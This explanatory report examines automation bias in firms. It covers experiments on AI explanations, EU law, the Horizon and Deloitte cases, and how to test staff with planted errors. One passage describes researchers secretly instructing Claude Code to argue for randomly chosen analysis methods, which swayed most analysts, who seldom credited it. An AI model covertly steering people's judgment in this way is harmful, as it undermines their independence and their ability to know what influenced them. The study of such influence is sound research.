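A newer version of the paper reaches a harsher conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as saying that showing only the AI's verdict improves decisions, while written explanations do not. People given written explanations were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. They followed more of its rejections, including rejections of proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance.

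*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its verdicts and 54% in the group that didn't. If those figures are right, most of the influence came from the verdict itself. The AI's explanations mattered mainly because they changed which verdicts people followed, which an overall acceptance rate would hardly show.

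Later judges can still reject a weak proposal that gets through, but a rejected proposal usually gets no second look, so a firm that screens ideas this way may lose good ones without finding out. The researchers suggest that the same caution could be useful in fraud or quality checks, where a false alarm does less harm than a miss, but they did not test this.

In this experiment, "wrong" means that four experts disagreed, and experts can undervalue an unusual idea. Press reports describe the 228 people as experienced evaluators, but a summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts. MIT Solve found novices gained most from the AI's help, so a firm with only experienced reviewers might see a smaller benefit.

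*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which compared AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations increased reliance somewhat but did not substantially change accuracy at any level of persuasiveness. Preliminary evidence suggests that the most persuasive ones made decisions worse.

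### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Companies keep people in charge partly because those people know things that aren't in the data. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use that knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

The researchers asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined whether hiring was the right answer. Participants learned from ten past decisions, then judged 20 applicants on education and experience alone and 20 more with personality fit added. The AI never had the personality fit ratings, and the researchers told participants so. For each applicant, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation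 and decided again, earning $0.075 for each correct decision.

Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw its reasoning, either a short version or a long one that reached the same conclusion in three different ways.

| | Recommendation only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
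| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once people could see personality fit, they used it. In every group, they agreed with the AI less and became more accurate. But both changes were smaller among those who read the AI's reasoning. The length of the reasoning made no difference to agreement, so cutting an explanation down to a paragraph may not solve the problem.

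The effect is modest: four extra points of agreement amount to fewer than one applicant in 20. The last row also slightly exaggerates the harm, because it compares each group with its own earlier score. Chen and colleagues report that reading the reasoning gave people a small advantage when they had the same information as the AI, so part of their smaller gain comes from a higher starting point.

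The task was also unrealistic because the personality rating was always right and relevant, whereas a real manager's impression of an applicant's personality is often wrong. In a company where managers overrate their own impressions, a little crowding out of those impressions might improve decisions.

### Charts of the factors behind a prediction

Many business tools explain a prediction with a chart instead of a paragraph. A lending tool, for example, might show that an applicant's income raised the score and a missed payment lowered it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested this kind of explanation on 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All saw an AI's verdict, and 102 also saw which features had influenced it.

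The AI was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time, to produce plenty of mistakes. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from wrong to right 0.6 times. The AI therefore made them slightly less accurate overall, as expected from advice no better than chance.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. People who felt they better understood how the AI reached its verdict made fewer wrong switches when their other attitudes were the same. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. People with those views made more wrong switches, and this effect was larger than the first.

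The evidence for this chain is weaker than the article's abstract implies. The researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation, and its correlation with wrong switches was just 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 tasks. People who had just followed the AI several times might well rate it as competent to justify having done so, so the switching could have caused the trust.

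Explanations of the whole model, such as a summary of its training data and known weaknesses, also have a mixed record. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, some studies found that they reduced automation bias and others found no effect. They seemed to help more with tables of figures than with text, which people can read and judge for themselves. That would favour using them for credit or demand models.

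Another option is to withhold the recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a test of Miller's proposal that the system give evidence about the possible answers and leave the person to choose. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants made little use of the evidence. Skitka's written scenarios showed that people can weigh conflicting evidence fairly when it is in front of them, but displaying it doesn't guarantee that they will read it.

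### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people don't read explanations critically, a company can try to make them think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. They called their designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for anything that interrupts a quick judgement. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it.

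These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A manager choosing software based on staff feedback would therefore tend to reject the version that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others, so the people most in need of help would gain the least.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* also cites studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed their own view first. But in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning still increased agreement with the AI, even though everyone had answered alone before seeing its answer. Matschak and colleagues recommend having users record their own judgement before they see an explanation, but participants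 in their study had already given a first answer, which is how the study could count the times they switched.

A recent experiment with data analysts gives some idea of how firmly people hold to a first view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes how Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin gave 50 experienced analysts a study of a fictional farm advice programme. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, and had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random, without distorting the data.

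The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the assistant had no influence. Some had stated a preference before they heard its arguments. They changed their minds in 60% of cases when the assistant disagreed with that preference and in 6% when it agreed.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't accepting mistakes, and some may have been persuaded by a good argument. The result is still awkward for a firm that relies on its analysts' independence. After the task, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the assistant's arguments in their answers, but only 15% said where it came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's.

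The assistant had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more closely on the numerical results and on a threshold the researchers had set in advance. When the assistant favoured the method that pointed to expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the other. A firm could likewise agree on a decision threshold before anyone runs the analysis, though the experiment did not compare analysts with and without one.

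Stating a preference in passing also commits people less than submitting a decision does. None of these studies shows how people would behave if a colleague later compared their first answer with their final one.

The main objection to deciding before seeing the AI's verdict is the time it takes. MIT Solve's tool saves about 95 hours on 2,900 applications, and most of that saving would probably disappear if reviewers had to read and judge every application first. Okoone suggests requiring extra checks only for decisions above a set financial or legal threshold. That would save time, but someone would have to recognise in advance which decisions exceed the threshold.

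### Training and expertise

Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the public and present the comparison as a sign that training can reduce automation bias. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In the easier rounds they could check the answer against a guide, so anyone who followed wrong advice from an AI ignored available evidence.

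| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to AI. The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI.

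Several things other than training could explain this. The public sample scored 52% in practice on a two-choice question, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove that difference. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

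Most importantly, every cadet had received the training. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to test cadets before and after a course, or randomly assign some to take it later.

They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice in 44% and 45% of cases respectively, and conclude that aversion to algorithms is far more common than automation bias. That comparison is doubtful because the number of cases they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the rejections seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

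Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the extensively tested ones, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The researchers see this as good calibration, but they chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it was uninformative, and staff who read a vendor's accuracy claims can be in the same position.

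The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker bias among experts doing their own work, which suggests that familiarity with a task may protect people better than a course about AI. In two of the studies that did find the bias, participants had relevant expertise but were doing a task outside their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic. A firm that moves an experienced credit analyst to checking AI-written marketing copy may therefore lose the benefit of that experience.

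The survey can only suggest this because it compares studies that used different tasks and tools. It also lists one study twice among the nine that found the bias, and the breakdown that follows adds up to ten. Only 12 of the 41 papers it reviewed tested their systems on the domain experts they were meant for, so there is little evidence about experienced managers.

### Who answers for the mistake

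Accountability had mixed effects on pilots and students, and the auditors in Swinney's study may have followed an expert system because its output was easy to defend. Accountability can only have such effects if people know they will have to answer for a decision, and in many companies they may not know this.

Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a serious error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake*, about a quarter each chose the employee who used the tool, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% weren't sure.

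The survey measured opinions, not how carefully anyone checks, but the disagreement could still matter. If an employee assumes that the risk team has vetted a pricing tool and the risk team assumes that the employee reviews each price, neither may look closely. In Matschak's experiment, people who held the AI more responsible for the outcome followed more of its wrong advice. Of the attitudes measured, this one had the strongest correlation with wrong switches (0.316), although it has the same timing problem as the others.

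The article also describes two costly mistakes. A retailer's AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, and an electronics company listed a flagship product at an 85% discount for three hours. In both cases an employee had written faulty instructions. Both were failures to monitor a system that acts on its own, so a rule about who signs off recommendations might not have prevented them. The examples came from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software.

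Naming one responsible person seems sensible, and the experiments suggest also specifying what that person must do. Kupfer's reminder of responsibility made participants feel more responsible but did not make them check more. Requiring someone to record which source they compared with the tool's output gives them a specific task, whereas only calling them "accountable" may just make them worry.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

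European law focuses on whether a person really makes the decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and national law, usually with a right to have a human step in. A lender may not avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee approve each decision.

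The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused credit to a woman in Germany after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA declined to tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

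The EU court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender makes the decision but only the agency can explain the score.

The ruling makes the way staff use a score legally important. An employee who almost always follows the score doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. But the test is how much the score influences the decision, regardless of whether the score is right or the employee checked it. A lender that follows a very accurate score in 98% of cases may "draw strongly" on it without any automation bias. If the lender instead overrode half of its scores at random, its decisions would look more human, but it would make worse loans. The court did not set a percentage, so a cautious lender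 could be tempted to encourage overrides for their own sake.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

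Article 26 in turn requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers some of the business decisions discussed so far. It includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software used to make decisions on promotion or dismissal or to monitor employees' performance. It also includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. A supplier can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a narrow preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

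Clearance prices, demand forecasts and stock recommendations are generally outside the list. A company's credit score is also outside it, since the rule on creditworthiness applies to natural persons. An AI that recommends which brand a firm should invest in, as in the consultants' experiment, would not be covered either. Companies mostly decide for themselves how to oversee these tools.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the rules apply, an employer in the EU has no duty under Article 14 to guard against automation bias, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

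The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system on the list contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. This right helps them challenge the decision, so the experiments on explanations don't count against it. For example, an applicant who learns that a lender used the wrong income figure can challenge the decision, even if the same explanation would not have helped the loan officer notice the error.

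### Does a duty to be aware reduce the bias?

There is little evidence that general awareness of automation bias reduces it. The best support comes from Skitka's cockpit training, which reduced only commission errors. Neither Kupfer's warning nor the lesson given to consultants on ChatGPT's limitations improved decisions.

Telling people what a particular tool leaves out looks more promising. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI could not see personality fit and gave them that rating. These participants followed the AI less and decided more accurately. Because they received the notice and the missing rating together, the experiment can't show whether the notice alone would have worked. It does suggest that telling a loan officer "this score does not include the applicant's new job" is more useful than saying "people tend to over-rely on scores".

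Article 14 allows for that kind of information, since it also requires that overseers can understand a system's limitations. But it sets no maximum error rate and specifies no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. A supplier could try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and an employer could add a short annual course. It is not yet clear whether regulators will accept this.

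The article also has no equivalent clause on rejecting good advice, although the recruiters with the better AI in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have lost more by overruling correct recommendations than by accepting wrong ones. An employer that trains its recruiters only to be suspicious of AI recommendations could comply with the law and hire less well.

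## How can one tell whether a company's decisions suffer from automation bias?

A company could satisfy Article 14 without learning whether its staff catch the software's mistakes. It can find out by investigating a decision that has gone wrong, or by testing its staff before that happens.

### What an investigation has to show

After a failure that involved software, it is easy to say that people trusted the computer too much. To justify that verdict, an investigator has to show three things:

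- The system's output was wrong.
- The person making the decision had other information that pointed elsewhere, or could have obtained it with reasonable effort.
- The person would have decided better without the system.

The hardest thing to show is that the software caused an error, because nobody sees the decision the person would have made alone. In the 100-decision example, about 35 of every 60 errors that staff made when the aid was wrong would have happened without it. Even in a company with a strong bias, then, it is more likely than not that the software didn't cause an error picked at random from those cases. An investigator needs evidence of how the person reached the decision, such as an earlier draft, an opinion recorded before the recommendation appeared, or a log of which documents they opened.

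### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. Independent postmasters ran many of these branches under contract and were liable for missing money. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never occurred. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered this before the installation began.

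The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales from 2000 until 2013, and to demand repayment from many more. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

Horizon's output was plainly wrong, and plenty of information contradicted it. Postmasters complained about false data almost as soon as the system arrived, and Members of Parliament later supported them. In 2019, a High Court judge accepted the main arguments of a group of about 555 claimants.

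It is less clear what the same decisions would have looked like without Horizon, because it supplied the evidence itself, not advice about it. Without Horizon there would have been no false losses and nobody to accuse. That shows the software caused the harm, but not that anyone deferred to it. A fairer comparison, though nobody can run it now, would be with an investigator who found the same shortfall in a clerk's handwritten ledger and heard the same protests from the postmaster. If investigators would have rechecked the ledger but did not question Horizon, trust in computers made the difference.

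### Trust in the computer or self-protection?

The inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. Employees who should have known but didn't may have shown automation bias by accepting the figures without looking further. Automation bias does not explain the conduct of those who knew and still presented the data as wholly reliable. Some employees may fall between these two groups, because someone can know that a system has bugs and still believe that a particular shortfall is real.

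The length of the affair suggests that self-protection mattered a great deal. Skitka concluded that automation bias often means failing to look for contrary evidence, but postmasters gave the Post Office such evidence for years. Even as their complaints grew louder, the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate" for the whole life of the first version of Horizon. An organisation that can recover money whenever its system shows a loss has a reason not to look for faults in that system.

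Other accounts give more than one explanation. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby blames an unreliable system and "management in denial", and adds that people rarely question computers that seem impressive. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people "made choices over two decades" and that the organisation had not listened to postmasters.

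Nobody can yet say how much each explanation contributed. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), the inquiry's chair wrote in July that he was still some months from publishing the remaining five volumes, which will contain the detailed evidence on who knew what. Police are also preparing files for prosecutors, and Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution. For now, automation bias plausibly explains why an individual auditor believed a shortfall, but it is a poor explanation of why the organisation resisted the complaints for so long. Training might help the auditor, but an organisation that protects its system needs somebody independent to hear complaints about it.

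### What the courts presumed

English law may have made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, a law reform body, recommended it. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right". If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it worked.

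A judge who applies this presumption accepts a machine's output by default, much as a person with automation bias does, but the judge is following a rule. The term "automation bias" therefore doesn't fit, although the effect on a defendant may be the same.

How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is disputed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Post Office lobbied for the change and then used it to prosecute postmasters without having to prove that Horizon worked. However, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on Post Office Scandal, a website that follows the affair, says its writer knows of no such case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Even unquoted, the presumption could still have helped the prosecution by sparing it work that it would otherwise have had to do in court. Postmasters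 would have found it very hard to prove a fault in a system whose records they couldn't inspect.

The presumption can't explain the decisions the Post Office made before any case reached a court. No rule of evidence required it to believe Horizon when it demanded money or chose to prosecute.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in early 2025. In February 2026, the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would require computer evidence to meet certain conditions before a criminal court could admit it (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). A month later, a member of the House of Lords complained that the presumption remained in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

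### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and an outside researcher then noticed errors in it (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

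Correspondence in the department's (DEWR's) *Documents released under FOI* describes the errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it accepted that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Its corrected version also revised the case summary.

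The output was wrong, and a search of a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books. The report would probably have been better without the AI on this point, since a person who formats references by hand may get a title wrong but seldom invents a book. The Deloitte case therefore meets the criteria more clearly than Horizon.

Even so, the letters don't show whether someone read the citations and believed them or nobody read them at all. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which suggests that staff skipped checks but doesn't explain why. They may have trusted the AI or run out of time.

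The known harm was limited. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000, and a spokesperson told CFO Dive that the firm had refunded over A$97,000. Deloitte says the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. Nobody has shown that the department made a worse decision because of them.

In both affairs, outsiders challenged the computer's output, while the organisation responsible either resisted or had missed the problem. Such cases become public only when someone persists, so, like pilots' confidential reports, they can show how a failure happens but not how often.

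### Why override logs don't settle it

Companies' software often logs every recommendation and what the user did with it. But as the 100-decision example showed, the acceptance rate alone is almost useless for detecting automation bias, because it counts accepted good advice and accepted bad advice alike.

The log also doesn't record how the person decided. If a manager approves a recommended price of €40, the entry is the same whether they checked competitors' prices and agreed, had already planned to charge €40, or clicked without reading. The log can't reveal omission errors at all.

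The time people spend reviewing recommendations gives a little more information. A manager who approves 200 recommendations in four minutes has spent 1.2 seconds on each and can't have checked them. But skimming may be sensible if the tool is nearly always right, and a manager who takes ten minutes over one recommendation may have been doing something else.

Adding results to the log helps only partly. If a planner accepts a forecast of 600 units and the company sells 450, the forecast was wrong, but accepting it was a mistake only if the planner could have known better at the time, which would not be the case if sales fell because of a storm no one could have predicted.

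A company also can't simply compare the recommendations its managers accepted with those they overrode, because managers tend to override unusual cases, which would have turned out differently whatever anyone did. The car parts retailer avoided this problem by choosing stores at random, but only for recommendations that its merchants had overridden.

### The outcomes nobody sees

For many decisions, a company can never complete the log. Suppose hiring software recommends 50 of 500 applicants, the recruiters agree with every recommendation, and the company hires all 50. Ten of them do badly, and their managers notice. Of the 450 rejected applicants, 60 would have done the job well, and recruiters would have chosen 15 of those 60 if they had read the applications without the software's advice. The software's influence caused those 15 rejections, but the company has no record that they were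 mistakes.

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which cases get a result. The gap in results may be worst where advice has the most influence, as advice to reject did in the MIT Solve experiment.

Recruiters sometimes hire someone the software rejected, but these hires don't represent the other rejected applicants, because the recruiters saw something special in them. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally decline and see who repays. This is a fair test of its decisions, but the lender loses money on some of the loans, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't afford. A cheaper option is to have experienced staff judge old applications without seeing the software's rating. The company can then compare its decisions with their judgments, though these are expert opinions rather than actual outcomes.

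### A test with planted errors

A company can avoid both problems by testing its staff on cases it already knows the answer to. It randomly assigns some people to work with the aid and others without it, gives everyone the same cases, and deliberately makes the aid wrong on some of them.

Suppose a company's software recommends whether to pay or query each supplier's invoice. The company tests its staff on 50 old invoices that auditors have since examined. The software's recommendation is right on 40 of them and wrong on 10. One of the wrong recommendations is to pay for 300 chairs although the delivery note in the file shows 30. One group of staff sees the recommendations, and a comparison group gets the same invoices and delivery notes without them.

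The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and staff must be able to find them. Otherwise the test does not measure automation bias. To measure omission errors, the company can use software that flags suspicious invoices and set it to leave some of them unflagged.

The difference between the two groups' error rates on the ten invoices with wrong advice measures automation bias. Their error rates on the other 40 show how many errors the software prevents, and so whether it does more good than harm.

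### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect the gap in the 100-decision example, which is a 60% error rate with wrong advice and 35% with no advice. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a difference this large if it exists. With the two error rates as *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average as *p̄*, the number of decisions needed in each group is about:

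[1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With proportions of 0.60 and 0.35, which average 0.475, the calculation gives 61.4, rounded up to 62 decisions per group. Only decisions where the advice was wrong count towards this number.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but ten decisions by one person are not, because a careful person tends to be careful on all ten. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the company has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. It then needs about 117 decisions per group, or 12 people making ten each. The correlation is a guess until the company has some data, and if it were 0.3, the test would need 23 people per group. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are this small, so adding one or two people to each is prudent.

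At three minutes an invoice, the 24 people in the example would spend two and a half hours each, or 60 hours in total. The company could instead wait for the software to make its own mistakes. If the software is wrong on 5% of invoices, each group would need about 1,240 invoices to include 62 wrong recommendations (62 ÷ 0.05). Someone would have to work out the right answer for every invoice in both groups to find the wrong recommendations, including those the software would have given to the group working without it. If the software were wrong on only 1%, each group would need about 6,200 invoices.

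The planted test is shorter because its software is wrong four times as often as the real software. That may distort the result, because people who keep finding mistakes in a tool become more suspicious of it. Planting errors at the real rate of 5% avoids this, but the work grows again:

| Planted errors per person | Decisions on wrong advice per group | People per group | Invoices per person |
|---|---|---|---|
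| 1 | 62 | 62 | 20 |
| 2 | 68 | 34 | 40 |
| 5 | 87 | 18 | 100 |
| 10 | 117 | 12 | 200 |

At this rate, planting errors does not reduce the amount of reading, since 62 people with 20 invoices each still read 1,240 in total. It only spares the company from having to find the mistakes itself. A firm with plenty of staff would do best near the top of the table, where the test takes each person about an hour and the errors are rare enough to seem normal.

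A gap of 25 points is also large. Detecting the smaller gap in Goddard's pooled medical experiments (54% against 42%) takes 271 independent decisions per group, or about 52 people making ten decisions each, which is more than many companies employ in a single role. In a small firm, a test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence of no bias.

Even a test that detects automation bias gives only a rough estimate of its size. If 37 of 62 people erred with the wrong advice and 22 of 62 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

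### The ethics and side effects of planted errors

Planting errors in live decisions would mean rejecting a real applicant or overcharging a real customer to test an employee. Testing employees on old cases avoids this, provided the company removes names and other personal details. However, the selective labels problem also applies here, because a test on a lender's past loans can't show how staff would treat the applicants the software usually rejects. Dell'Acqua had the right answer for every applicant, but few companies do.

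The test also deceives staff, at least briefly. A company can tell them in advance that it sometimes checks its tools with false recommendations, without saying when. Many people would consider this fairer than a secret test, but it will make staff more alert. The comparison is still valid if both groups hear the same announcement, although the measured bias will probably be smaller than on an ordinary day. Testing in a quiet room has a similar effect, so staff should take the test among their usual emails and phone calls.

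Ten decisions are too few for managers to judge individuals by their scores. Someone who errs on 35% of such cases in the long run has about a 9% chance of getting six or more out of ten wrong. In a group of 12 people with that error rate, one would typically look as bad as the average person who had followed wrong advice. People who fear for their jobs may also reject good recommendations to seem vigilant.

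Finally, the test may change how staff use the software afterwards. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people who watched a model make mistakes became less willing to use it, so a company that plants ten errors and never mentions them could lead staff to rely on the software too little instead of too much. It should then tell staff which errors it planted and how often the real software is wrong. But an occasional planted error might keep staff checking, much as automation with varying reliability kept people alert in the 1993 flight simulation.
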